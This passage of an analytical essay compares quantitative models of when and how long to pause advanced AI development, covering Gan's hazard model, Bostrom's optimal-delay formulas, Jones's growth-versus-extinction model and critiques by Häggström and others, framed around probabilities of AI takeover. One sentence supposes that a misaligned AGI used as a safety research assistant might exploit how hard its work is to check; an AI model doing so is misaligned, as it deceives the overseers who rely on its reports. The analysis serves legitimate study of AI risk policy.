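In the group's example, that period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The chance falls to around 40 percent under a *safety-case regime*, in which independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's work and the government sets a limit on that risk. The United States stays ahead of China in this scenario. The group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is, and it offers these numbers only "for the sake of example".

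Gan treats the regime as though it were a 12-month pause at the start of the period. Capabilities stand still for a year while safety research continues at its usual rate, and development then follows its full-speed course, a year late. With the formula for $P$ above, the 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386 and the 40 percent probability to 0.511. Gan asks how productive a year of research would have to be to get from one to the other. Writing $\sigma$ for the monthly rate of safety progress, he solves

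$$\frac{0.00235\,(1-e^{-12\sigma})}{\sigma}+1.386\,e^{-12\sigma}=0.511.$$

The first term is the hazard during the pause, when developers are still running the system that automates coding. It starts at 0.00235 a month and adds up to about 0.018 over the year. The second term is the full-speed hazard after the extra research has reduced it. The solution is $\sigma = 0.086$, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all remaining later hazard, and a year removes 64.4 percent.

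Researchers would be making very fast progress if they halved the risk every eight months. At a steady decline of 10 percent a year, halving it would take more than six years.

Gan says that translating the regime into a pause is a modelling assumption and that nobody has measured safety research in units of hazard. The 8.3 percent therefore rests on judgement, and modest changes to that judgement change the figure a lot. The table shows the solutions to his equation for other values of the risk under the regime, with the risk at full speed kept at 75 percent.

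| Risk under the regime | Later hazard removed per month | Later hazard removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.5% | 85% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 64% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 36% |

Even if the 40 percent is right, 8.3 percent is probably too high for research alone. Gan attributes the whole improvement to a year of ordinary research at the beginning, but the AI Futures Project expects its regime to reduce risk in other ways too. The regime would give companies a reason to choose safer but more expensive designs, spend more on monitoring and withdraw models that misbehave, and it would slow development most when the danger was greatest.

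Two probabilities also aren't enough to determine the shape of a curve. Gan assumes a constant rate, but the probability could also fall from 75 to 40 percent in one year if most of the drop came early, or if there were a breakthrough in the eleventh month.

The rate would also be hard to believe over a much longer delay than the one Gan studies. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If research removed 8.3 percent of the hazard every month for those ten years, only about one part in 30,000 would be left, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a judgement about a single year.

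The benefit of a year also depends on what developers do with it. Gan assumes that safety research normally gets 5 percent of a company's computing power, and that half of its progress needs no dedicated computing power because developers also learn by studying deployed models. If a company used all its computing power to serve customers during a pause, safety research would continue at half speed and remove about 40 percent of later hazard in a year. If it instead moved computing power from capability research to safety research, it would remove about 89 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but a pause could lose much of its benefit if developers treated it as a break from research. Extra computing power also has diminishing returns, since under Gan's assumptions giving safety research 20 times its usual share makes it less than three times as fast.

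People who agree on how productive research is may still disagree about the value of an extra year, because they start from different estimates of the risk. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Ignoring the small risk from the pause itself, a year of research at his fitted rate would lower a 75 percent risk by 36 percentage points, a 25 percent risk by 15 and a 5 percent risk by 3.

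## How the best length depends on what is valued

Suppose an immediate launch has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is then about 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19 percent. After that, the deaths during another year of waiting would take more from average life expectancy than a safer launch would add. Bostrom treats every future year of life as equally valuable, however distant and however many years the person has already had. He also gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. Someone who accepts his estimates of the danger can still reject any of these choices, and some of the alternatives lengthen the best delay from years to decades.

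### Impatience and a better life

Many people care less about a benefit the later it comes, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a year of life 23 years in the future counts half as much as a year lived now. Bostrom uses the rate only for pure time preference, which means caring less about benefits simply because they come later. The death rate already accounts for the chance of dying before they arrive.

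A 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay in the example from 9.4 years to 11.3. Without discounting, the 1,400 years of life people can expect after a successful launch are worth 35 times the 40 years they can expect without one. Discounting reduces these values to about 33 and 18 years, so a successful launch is worth less than twice as much as never launching. This smaller gain justifies less risk to people's present lives, and the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

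Discounting instead shortens the best delay if life after launch would be much better than life now, because a delay then postpones something people are impatient to have. If life would be twice as good, the best delay at a 3 percent discount rate drops to 6.7 years. The table gives the best delay in years for the same example, calculated from Bostrom's formulas.

| Life after launch | No discounting | 1.5 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
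|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Better without limit | 9.1 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the two effects cancel when life after launch is about 23 percent better than life now. Most people who expect superintelligence to go well expect a much larger improvement, so for them impatience is usually a reason to launch sooner.

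Better lives stop making much difference beyond a certain point. Going from ten times as good to infinitely good takes only about half a year off the best delay at 3 percent. Once life after launch is good enough, the years before it hardly matter in comparison, and people should simply maximise their chance of reaching it. A further year of waiting helps with that if it makes the launch safer by more than enough to offset the deaths and the impatience during the year. Writing $m_0$ for the yearly hazard of death before launch, $\rho$ for the discount rate and $r$ for the continuous rate of safety progress (0.105 when a year removes a tenth of the risk), the time to launch is when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

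$$\frac{m_0+\rho}{m_0+\rho+r}.$$

With a 3 percent discount rate, this comes to 34 percent, so even the promise of a perfect life would not justify launching at 50 percent in this example.

### Reluctance to gamble with one's life

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom thinks many would still refuse with a $10,000 bonus added. But someone who only wanted to maximise average lifespan would take the bet for any bonus, however small.

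He represents this reluctance by making each extra year count for less the more years a person has. In his main version, the value of a life is its total discounted, quality-weighted years, raised to the power $1-\gamma$. A higher $\gamma$ means more caution, and a $\gamma$ of zero means none. He takes 0.26 from health economics research as a typical value and uses 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high alternatives.

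In the case with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, a $\gamma$ of 0.26 lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch from 25 percent to 21. The low and high values of $\gamma$ give best delays of 7.7 and 9.0 years. Bostrom also tries a curve under which the value of a life cannot exceed a fixed ceiling, and the best delay is then 7.4 years.

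These changes are small, partly because a value of 0.26 describes someone rather willing to take risks. That person would take the double-or-nothing bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, and would accept an 82 percent chance of immediate death for an 18 percent chance of a life ten times as long. It's hard to believe that most people would. The estimates presumably come from choices between ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about how people would value living for centuries.

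A much stronger version of the same idea is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. People who hold this view should want a significantly longer delay, since the old would gain little from a successful launch and so there is less reason to risk the lives of the young, who would lose the most if it failed. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks people are confusing old age with the illness, loneliness and lost abilities that now come with it. He cites research on hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people still value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as their thirtieth.

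No single length of delay is best for everyone, because people who are old or ill cannot wait as long as people who are young and healthy. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off people should usually aim for an earlier launch, because the worst-off have less to lose and more to gain.

### Why extra income justifies less risk than extra years

In Bostrom's analysis, the benefit of advanced AI is mostly additional life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins instead with much faster economic growth. In its main example, an AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year it runs.

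People should turn the AI off when another year of growth is no longer worth the danger. The comparison requires a price for life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If $v$ is that multiple, $g$ the growth rate and $\delta$ the yearly risk of extinction, the right time to stop is when

$$v = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

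In his example, $g/\delta$ is 10. The multiple starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need for another dollar. They should therefore run the AI until the multiple reaches 10.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the value falls faster than that. If the consumption counterpart of Bostrom's $\gamma$ for length of life is 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If it is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and a 2 percent risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never turn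 the AI on in any of these cases, because $g/\delta$ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth more than that.

Unlimited wealth makes little difference to this. When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite consumption would make an average American only about a sixth better off by this measure, so such a person should refuse any gamble on unlimited wealth that carries more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

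Extra income loses value faster than extra years of life do as people get more of each. Jones therefore finds that people who would accept very little extinction risk for higher income alone can reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also lowers death rates.

The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits. A person who expects AI to make everyone rich but doubts that it will greatly lengthen lives should find a risk of even a few percent hard to justify, unless they are poor. Jones points out that people with low incomes would accept more risk because extra consumption matters more to them.

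Jones's model doesn't include safety research, so it can't give a best delay. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to cover decisions about pausing. Houlden later found that his code had sometimes settled on a locally best pause and missed a better one. In the corrected version, the best pause is sometimes longer than zero.

### Counting people who might exist

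People who take the impersonal view can accept much longer delays. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that every second of delay loses trillions of possible lives, but he still put safety before speed because delay loses only a tiny share of a vast future. If the resources within humanity's reach last a billion years, waiting one year loses about a billionth of what people could achieve with them, while a failed AI launch loses all of it.

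Even on this view, the best delay can be finite. If each year of waiting loses a billionth of the future's value and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, as in the example, the best time to launch is about 170 years from now. By then, another year of work would remove less than roughly a billionth of the original risk, so waiting longer would lose more than it gained.

Humanity might not survive that long for other reasons, and this is the only cost of waiting in Binder's model. If $d$ is the constant yearly danger of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would end, and the catastrophe probability starts at $p_0$, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and a launch at time $t$ is

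$$e^{-dt}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right).$$

The first factor shrinks with every year of waiting and the second grows. Their product is largest when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

$$\frac{d}{d+r}.$$

This is the formula above for an unlimited prize, with the discount rate set to zero and $d$ in place of the death rate. Ordinary deaths no longer enter the formula, because other people are born and humanity continues. Since $d$ is much smaller than the death rate, the best delay is much longer.

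| Yearly danger of extinction from other causes | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |

The delay is limited in every row. Never launching can't be the best choice in Binder's model, however dangerous the AI, because a constant background danger is certain to destroy humanity eventually, so any chance of a successful launch is better than none. This conclusion depends on the background danger staying constant. Humanity might find other ways to reduce it, which would weaken the reason to launch. Binder also treats all successful futures as equally good and leaves out futures worse than extinction.

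The smallest figure in the table comes from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022). It adds up the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* of the risk from asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics, and gets about 0.003 percent a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times the risk those dangers add in a year. If they were the only dangers of waiting, he thinks humanity could delay advanced AI for a thousand years without adding much risk.

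But Ord considers new technologies far more dangerous than asteroids or nuclear war. His estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers created by people add up to about 8 percent over this century, close to the 10 percent he gives for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little over 0.08 percent a year, which would make the best delay in Binder's model about 39 years. McAleese therefore doubts that a delay of many centuries would be wise.

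These other dangers can also be a reason to hurry, because an aligned superintelligence that came first could help humanity cope with the others as they arrive. But McAleese points out that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit or leave humanity worse off. He prefers slowing all the dangerous technologies while speeding up the protective ones. If that were possible, a long delay to AI would carry much less risk.

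Binder noticed that a safety advance could leave humanity worse off because people apply different risk thresholds. In the basic example, someone who cares mostly about living to see the benefits should launch once the risk falls below 19 percent, while humanity as a whole might do best to wait until it is below 1 percent. If researchers published a safety technique that cut the risk from 25 percent to 15, a self-interested developer who had been waiting would launch. That launch would be safer than one without the technique, but humanity could still be worse off if others would otherwise have had time to prevent it or make it safer still.

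### Shared early years, disputed later ones

In the basic example, the best delay is 9.4 years on the person-affecting view and 38 years on the impersonal view with a background danger of 0.1 percent. In Bostrom's model, about 61 percent of the people alive today would die during a 38-year wait. That delay gives the average person alive today about 565 more years, compared with 700 from launching immediately. So someone who counts only existing people should prefer an immediate launch, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, to the delay that is best for humanity's long-term survival.

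On both views, waiting 9.4 years is still better than launching now. It raises the average living person's expected years from 700 to about 910, and humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 50 to 81 percent. Waiting 38 years would raise that chance to 95 percent, so the first 9.4 years provide about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

The views agree even more closely in the fast-start case, where the risk falls from 50 percent to 18 percent in two years and then declines slowly. Every combination of discount rate and quality of life in the earlier table gives a best delay of exactly two years. On the impersonal view, the best delay is about four years if the background danger is 1 percent a year, and about 46 years if it is 0.1 percent. All the views compared therefore support a delay of at least two years, but they differ on whether to continue it for up to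 about four more decades while the risk declines slowly.

This agreement disappears when the initial risk is low and progress is steady. If the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the basic person-affecting model favours launching at once, whereas the impersonal view with a background danger of 0.1 percent favours waiting about 16 years.

### Objections to adding up life-years

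A LessWrong reader based an objection on Bostrom's footnote about the share of people killed. Bostrom's model scores a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. The reader argued that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants. They concluded that anyone who rejects the certain killing should reject the gamble too.

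The argument also holds for less extreme numbers. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Choosing to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries would also be an atrocity.

Bostrom replied that he had never meant the 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk. The simple model leaves out how benefits are distributed and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and he built the later models partly to add such factors. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the two score the same. A lottery that gave everyone equal chances would still produce very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would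 object to.

These replies explain why the certain killing seems worse, but they don't answer much of the reader's argument. Concern about unequal outcomes favours everyone dying together, which is an odd reason to prefer that outcome. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene than to a company deciding whether to launch. Because the objection relies on the value of having descendants, it is strongest against the person-affecting view taken alone.

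Other readers argued that existing people care about what happens after they die. They want their children to live happily and humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. But no opposing preference offsets concern for humanity's survival, which he left for later work.

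A critic on LessWrong tested the view that only the welfare of existing people counts by imagining that everyone became infertile but could otherwise expect a happy life. On that view this would be no disaster, but the critic was confident that practically any politician would call it one. The critic also complained that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

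Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and wanted to see what it implies on its own. He also doubted that real policy gives much weight to the distant future, since governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and often leave their successors in debt. Another reader defended him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked plainly about human extinction did not judge it uniquely bad.

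That is evidence that people give the distant future less weight than *Astronomical Waste* would suggest, but not that they give it none. Even a moderate weight changes the best delay. Suppose someone values humanity's survival, separately from the lives of people now alive, at 1,400 life-years for each of those people, which is as much as a long life is worth to them. With a background danger of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay in the basic example rises from 9.4 years to about 16. At a tenth of that value, it is a little over 10. Ordinary concern for posterity is therefore a reason for a somewhat longer delay, but only people who care about almost nothing except posterity would choose 38 years.

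Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being when he should be asking what they want. He expects that if you asked average people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. Häggström offers no survey, but his guess is plausible and hard to reconcile with a $\gamma$ of 0.26. A defender of Bostrom could answer that such people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism and rejects it as a basis for risking everyone's life.

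Häggström is most critical of Bostrom's silence about consent. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, may be too much to ask. He would instead require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence. When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that working out the consequences of each choice can help whoever makes the decision, and that the decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate.

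That justifies doing the calculation, but a developer whose calculation favoured launching would still have no right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf. Consent is also hard to apply evenly, because a majority vote to launch would expose the minority to a danger it had refused, while a vote to wait would leave some of the old and the sick to die waiting, though they may have voted to launch.

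## Developing quickly and pausing late

People who agree on how long to delay advanced AI can still disagree about when to delay it. Developers could slow down now, while AGI is some way off, or hurry towards AGI and pause once they have it. Bostrom favours the second approach, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects a month of waiting to improve safety most if it comes after AGI exists but before developers scale it up and deploy it widely.

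### The surgical pause

Others had suggested a late pause before Bostrom modelled one. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander summarised a debate about pausing AI, including a position known as the surgical pause. Its supporters argued that alignment researchers do better work when they have more advanced AI to experiment on, so a six-month pause should come right before somebody invents dangerous AI. This was an argument against the immediate pause that the open letter of 2023 demanded.

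A surgical pause lasts as long as the leader can wait without being overtaken. Alexander imagined that the West was about to create dangerous AI and that China was two years behind. The right length would then be "1.9999 years", which gives researchers the most time without letting China create it first. In Bostrom's model, diminishing returns can end the pause sooner. If the initial risk were 20 percent, the West would resume after 1.3 years under his figures, with about eight months of its lead unused.

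Alexander noted that the plan depends on knowing when dangerous AI is about to arrive and how large the lead is, and that perhaps nobody knows either. Supporters proposed being very conservative about both. He considered the surgical pause more a plea to be strategic about timing than a worked-out plan.

### Faster progress once AGI exists

Bostrom splits the time before launch into two parts. The first lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause after that:

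$$T_{\text{launch}} = T_{\text{AGI}} + T_{\text{pause}}.$$

Before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems, work on theory and develop techniques that they hope will scale. But they can't test their ideas on AGI itself, and they don't know which algorithms and architecture it will use. Bostrom assumes moderate progress in this period, removing 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

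Once developers have the actual system, researchers can run it in a restricted environment and look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities. They can build oversight around the finished model instead of guessing what it will be like. They may also be able to use the AGI as a research assistant. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers use up the most promising ideas. He divides the pause into four stages, and the last column of the table shows how far the risk falls if it is 50 percent when the pause begins.

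| Stage of the pause | Length | Remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Long tail | No limit | 2% | 11% after 30 more years |

(In some of his scenarios, researchers remove 10 percent a year in the third stage.)

Bostrom assumes these rates, which nobody can measure without an AGI to study. They are not especially optimistic. The burst is so short that it removes only about 30 percent of the risk, and the whole first year removes 43 percent. Gan's fitted figure for a year of ordinary research before AGI exists is higher, at 64 percent of the later hazard. But Bostrom's reasons for expecting a burst are stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Having the real system clearly helps researchers find and fix failures they can observe. Using it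 as a research assistant is less reliable, because automated safety research is hard to check and a misaligned AGI might exploit that.

### How long the late pause should last

Bostrom first takes the arrival date of AGI as given and asks only how long to wait after that. The table shows some of his results when researchers remove 5 percent of the risk each year before AGI arrives. Each column starts from a different probability of catastrophe if developers launched AGI today, and work done before AGI arrives lowers that probability before the pause begins.

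| AGI arrives in | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

These results use his standard assumptions, including a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and a typical reluctance to gamble. Most of the pauses last between a few months and a few years, and they are shorter when researchers have had more time to work beforehand.

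Many of the pauses end exactly when safety progress slows. If AGI were available today, Bostrom's formulas imply that waiting longer during the burst would be worthwhile as long as the remaining risk was above roughly 2 percent. The cutoff rises to 8 or 9 percent during the year of fast progress, nearly 30 percent in the slower years, and about 43 percent at the start of the long tail. Someone who starts with a 20 percent risk therefore waits through the fast year, which brings the risk down to 10 percent, and then launches.

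A pause that ends at the best time can still leave a high risk. If the risk starts at 99 percent, the best time to launch is after 6.3 years, when the risk is still 40 percent. By then research has become so slow that, in this model, waiting longer would harm existing people more than it helped them. A person who puts more weight on humanity's survival should wait longer.

The burst gives developers a reason to pause when the initial risk is low and keeps the pause short when the risk is high. If there were no burst and researchers removed a steady 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice at a 5 percent initial risk would be to launch at once. At a 50 percent initial risk, the best delay would be about nine years instead of 1.3.

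The death rate also affects the best pause when the initial risk is 50 percent. Replacing Bostrom's death rate with the actual, lower one lengthens that pause from 1.3 years to nearly six, because the slower years of research become worth waiting for. At initial risks of 5 and 20 percent, the best pauses are 1.3 years or less and barely change. "Slow to berth" could therefore mean a pause of a few months or most of a decade, depending on how dangerous AGI is when it arrives.

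### Speeding up first

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward, even to the present day, as well as choose the length of the pause. He reports each launch date relative to AGI's default arrival date. If AGI would otherwise take five years and the risk today is 50 percent, his result is minus 3.7 years. This means reaching AGI immediately, pausing for 1.3 years and launching 3.7 years before the default date.

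His results are easier to compare when stated as launch dates counted from today. The dates are then the same whether AGI would have taken 5, 10 or 20 years.

| Progress before AGI and in the slower years | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 7.2 years | 10.0 years | 10.7 years |
| 10% a year | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 8.0 years | 9.5 years | 9.9 years |

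At low and moderate risks, developers should speed up a great deal if AGI is still many years away. When the risk is 80 percent or more, the best launch date is at least seven years away, so they should speed up only if AGI would otherwise arrive too late to leave time for a pause before that date. For example, if AGI would take ten years and the risk is 99 percent, they should still launch after the ten years are up, but develop AGI at least seven months early to leave time for the most productive part of the pause.

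Speeding up can mean accepting much more risk. If AGI would take 20 years and the risk today is 50 percent, 20 years of safety work and a pause of 11 months would bring the risk down to about 10 percent. Under Bostrom's plan of reaching AGI at once and pausing for 1.3 years, the risk would be 26 percent. He finds the plan better for people alive today because, at the death rate he assumes, about 41 percent of them would die during the longer wait.

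The calculation assumes that hurrying doesn't shrink the burst of safety progress during the pause. Bostrom subtracts only the risk that the skipped years of preparation would have removed. But that preparation might also make the pause more productive, for instance by giving researchers better tools for inspecting the finished system, and a rushed project might choose an architecture that is harder to understand. Either effect would weaken the case for hurrying.

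A more serious problem is that developers have to speed up before they know whether they will be able to pause. The table shows the risk at launch if AGI would take five years by default and the initial risk is 50 percent.

| | With a 1.3-year pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in five years | 20% | 39% |
| AGI arrives now | 26% | 50% |

By Bostrom's measure of value, hurrying is slightly better than taking the full five years if the pause happens, and much worse if it doesn't. His formulas imply that hurrying is the better choice only if the pause is at least 78 percent likely. At the actual death rate, the best launch date in this example is nearly six years away even if the pause is certain, so there would be little reason to bring AGI forward by more than a few months.

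Häggström objects to the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That fairly describes the results in which developers speed up, but the case for a late pause doesn't depend on them. In Bostrom's model, a late pause is usually worthwhile even if AGI arrives exactly when it would have anyway. Bostrom also thinks the arrival date is hard to change much, because it depends on technical difficulty and competitive investment, while company leaders or governments may have more control over a pause at the end. He expects a small change in the length of the pause to matter more than an equally small change in the arrival date. The case for pausing late is therefore much stronger than the case for developing quickly.

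### Danger from standing still

In Bostrom's main model, people die of ordinary causes during the pause, but an AGI can't cause a catastrophe until developers launch it. Gan drops that assumption and gets a very different answer about timing.

He divides the danger from AI into two kinds. *State hazard* is the danger of operating a system of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the system runs. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a more capable system whose properties are still unknown. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. The distinction comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk".

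With $F$ for capability, $\dot F$ for the speed at which it rises and $S$ for the stock of safety knowledge, Gan's monthly hazard is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $h$ is the state hazard and $k$ is the step hazard per unit of capability, both before any protection from safety research. Each increase of about 0.69 in $S$ halves the total. If developers halve their speed, they spend twice as long at each level of capability, which doubles the danger from running the systems but leaves the danger from advancing unchanged. If they stop, the step hazard disappears until they resume, but the state hazard continues.

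Slowing down can therefore do harm if nobody learns anything from the extra time. In one of Gan's examples, a regulator limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power, and the transition takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieved nothing in those months, the limit would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### What a month of waiting is worth

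An extra month of safety research makes every later month less dangerous. Its value therefore depends on how much danger still lies ahead. If $m$ is the knowledge gained in a month, $A$ the total hazard still ahead and $w$ the hazard of standing still for a month, Gan's net saving from a short pause is about

$$v = mA - w$$

for each month it lasts.

He applies this to the AI Futures Project's 18-month example, with its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. At the start, $m$ is 0.086, $A$ is 1.386 and $w$ is 0.002, so a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. By itself, that would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent. The table gives the values for later months, calculated from Gan's formulas with safety research at its usual share of computing power.

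| Start of the pause | Saved by a month's research | Added by standing still | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The saving from a pause falls slowly for a year and then sharply, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for the first year and then accelerates as AI speeds up its own development. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Until then, almost all of the danger is still ahead and the existing systems are fairly safe to run, so research is very valuable and waiting adds little risk. By month 17, the systems are so dangerous that running them for another month adds more hazard than the research removes.

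The turning point depends on how developers use the pause. A pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7 if they move computing power from capability research to safety research, but only until month 14.8 if they use all of it to serve customers. In the first case, a month at the start saves 0.255.

These figures assume that the company later resumes at its old pace. Gan's computing power doubles every six months, so a company that waited could resume faster and spend less time with each dangerous system. In that case, a year's pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything from it, whereas a pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it. But this benefit disappears if moving faster makes each step more dangerous, and rushing to catch up could then make the pause harmful.

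### When to start a year-long pause

Gan's basic calculation assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage, which Bostrom denies. Gan therefore also tests cases where research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, and where half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. In Gan's scenario, developers pause for 12 months, move the computing power from capability research to safety, and then follow the original path a year late.

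| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Fall in catastrophe probability if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

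Starting the pause at once is best even if research productivity triples. Productivity rises with capability, which grows slowly at first, so it doesn't double until about month 16, when the systems are already very dangerous to keep running. The extra productivity would also add little, because a year of research at the start removes almost 90 percent of the later hazard.

That second reason applies only to a long pause. By the same formulas, if developers could pause for one month and productivity tripled, the best start would be around month 10 even if no knowledge went out of date. The pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 7.0 percentage points instead of 6.5. A country with a short lead therefore has slightly more reason to pause late than one with a lead long enough for a full year's pause.

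If half the early knowledge goes out of date but productivity stays constant, the best start is month 2.1, and waiting until then gains only 0.03 points. The best start moves to month 9.2 only if productivity also rises, and even then waiting gains only 3.1 points. A slower transition would leave more room for a late pause. When Gan extends the transition to 36 months, the loss of early knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21.3.

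Someone unsure which row of the table is right has more to lose by waiting. If developers start the pause at once when they should have waited until month 9.2, they give up 3.1 points. If they wait until month 9.2 when productivity is constant and early knowledge lasts, they give up nine points, because the pause lowers the probability by about 51 points instead of 60. Gan also tries ten versions of how safety research might work. A pause that starts in month 1.5 and moves computing power to safety lowers the probability in all ten, by 21 to 68 points. Requiring companies to do their AI research with older models, which delays development mostly near the end, has effects ranging from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise.

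A limit on monthly danger can force a pause to start later than the date that minimises total risk. Suppose a regulator caps the hazard at 0.15 a month in the case where productivity triples and half the knowledge fades. A pause that starts before month 13.5 leaves the final systems too dangerous to meet the cap, and after month 15.8 the hazard has already exceeded it. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 without the cap. Under the much stricter cap in Gan's main scenario, 0.0492 a month, no starting date works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months and the lead allows only 12.

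### Choosing between an early and a late pause

Gan's early pause and Bostrom's late one are closer in time than they sound. Gan's month 0 comes when AI can already do all the work of software engineers, so his results don't show that developers should stop before then. Bostrom's pause begins once there are systems able to serve as AGI, which is probably near the end of Gan's 18 months. They therefore disagree largely about whether to stop before or after AI's final acceleration.

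Part of the difference between Gan and Bostrom comes from where Gan's model ends. Gan counts danger only until AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, because he assumes that a system still under control at that point can help align its successors. A pause at the end of the model therefore can't reduce later danger, since the model doesn't count any. If the danger continued, knowledge gained during a late pause would reduce all the danger that followed, and Gan finds that such a pause can then be worthwhile. Bostrom assumes nearly the opposite, that all the danger comes at launch, after the pause is over.

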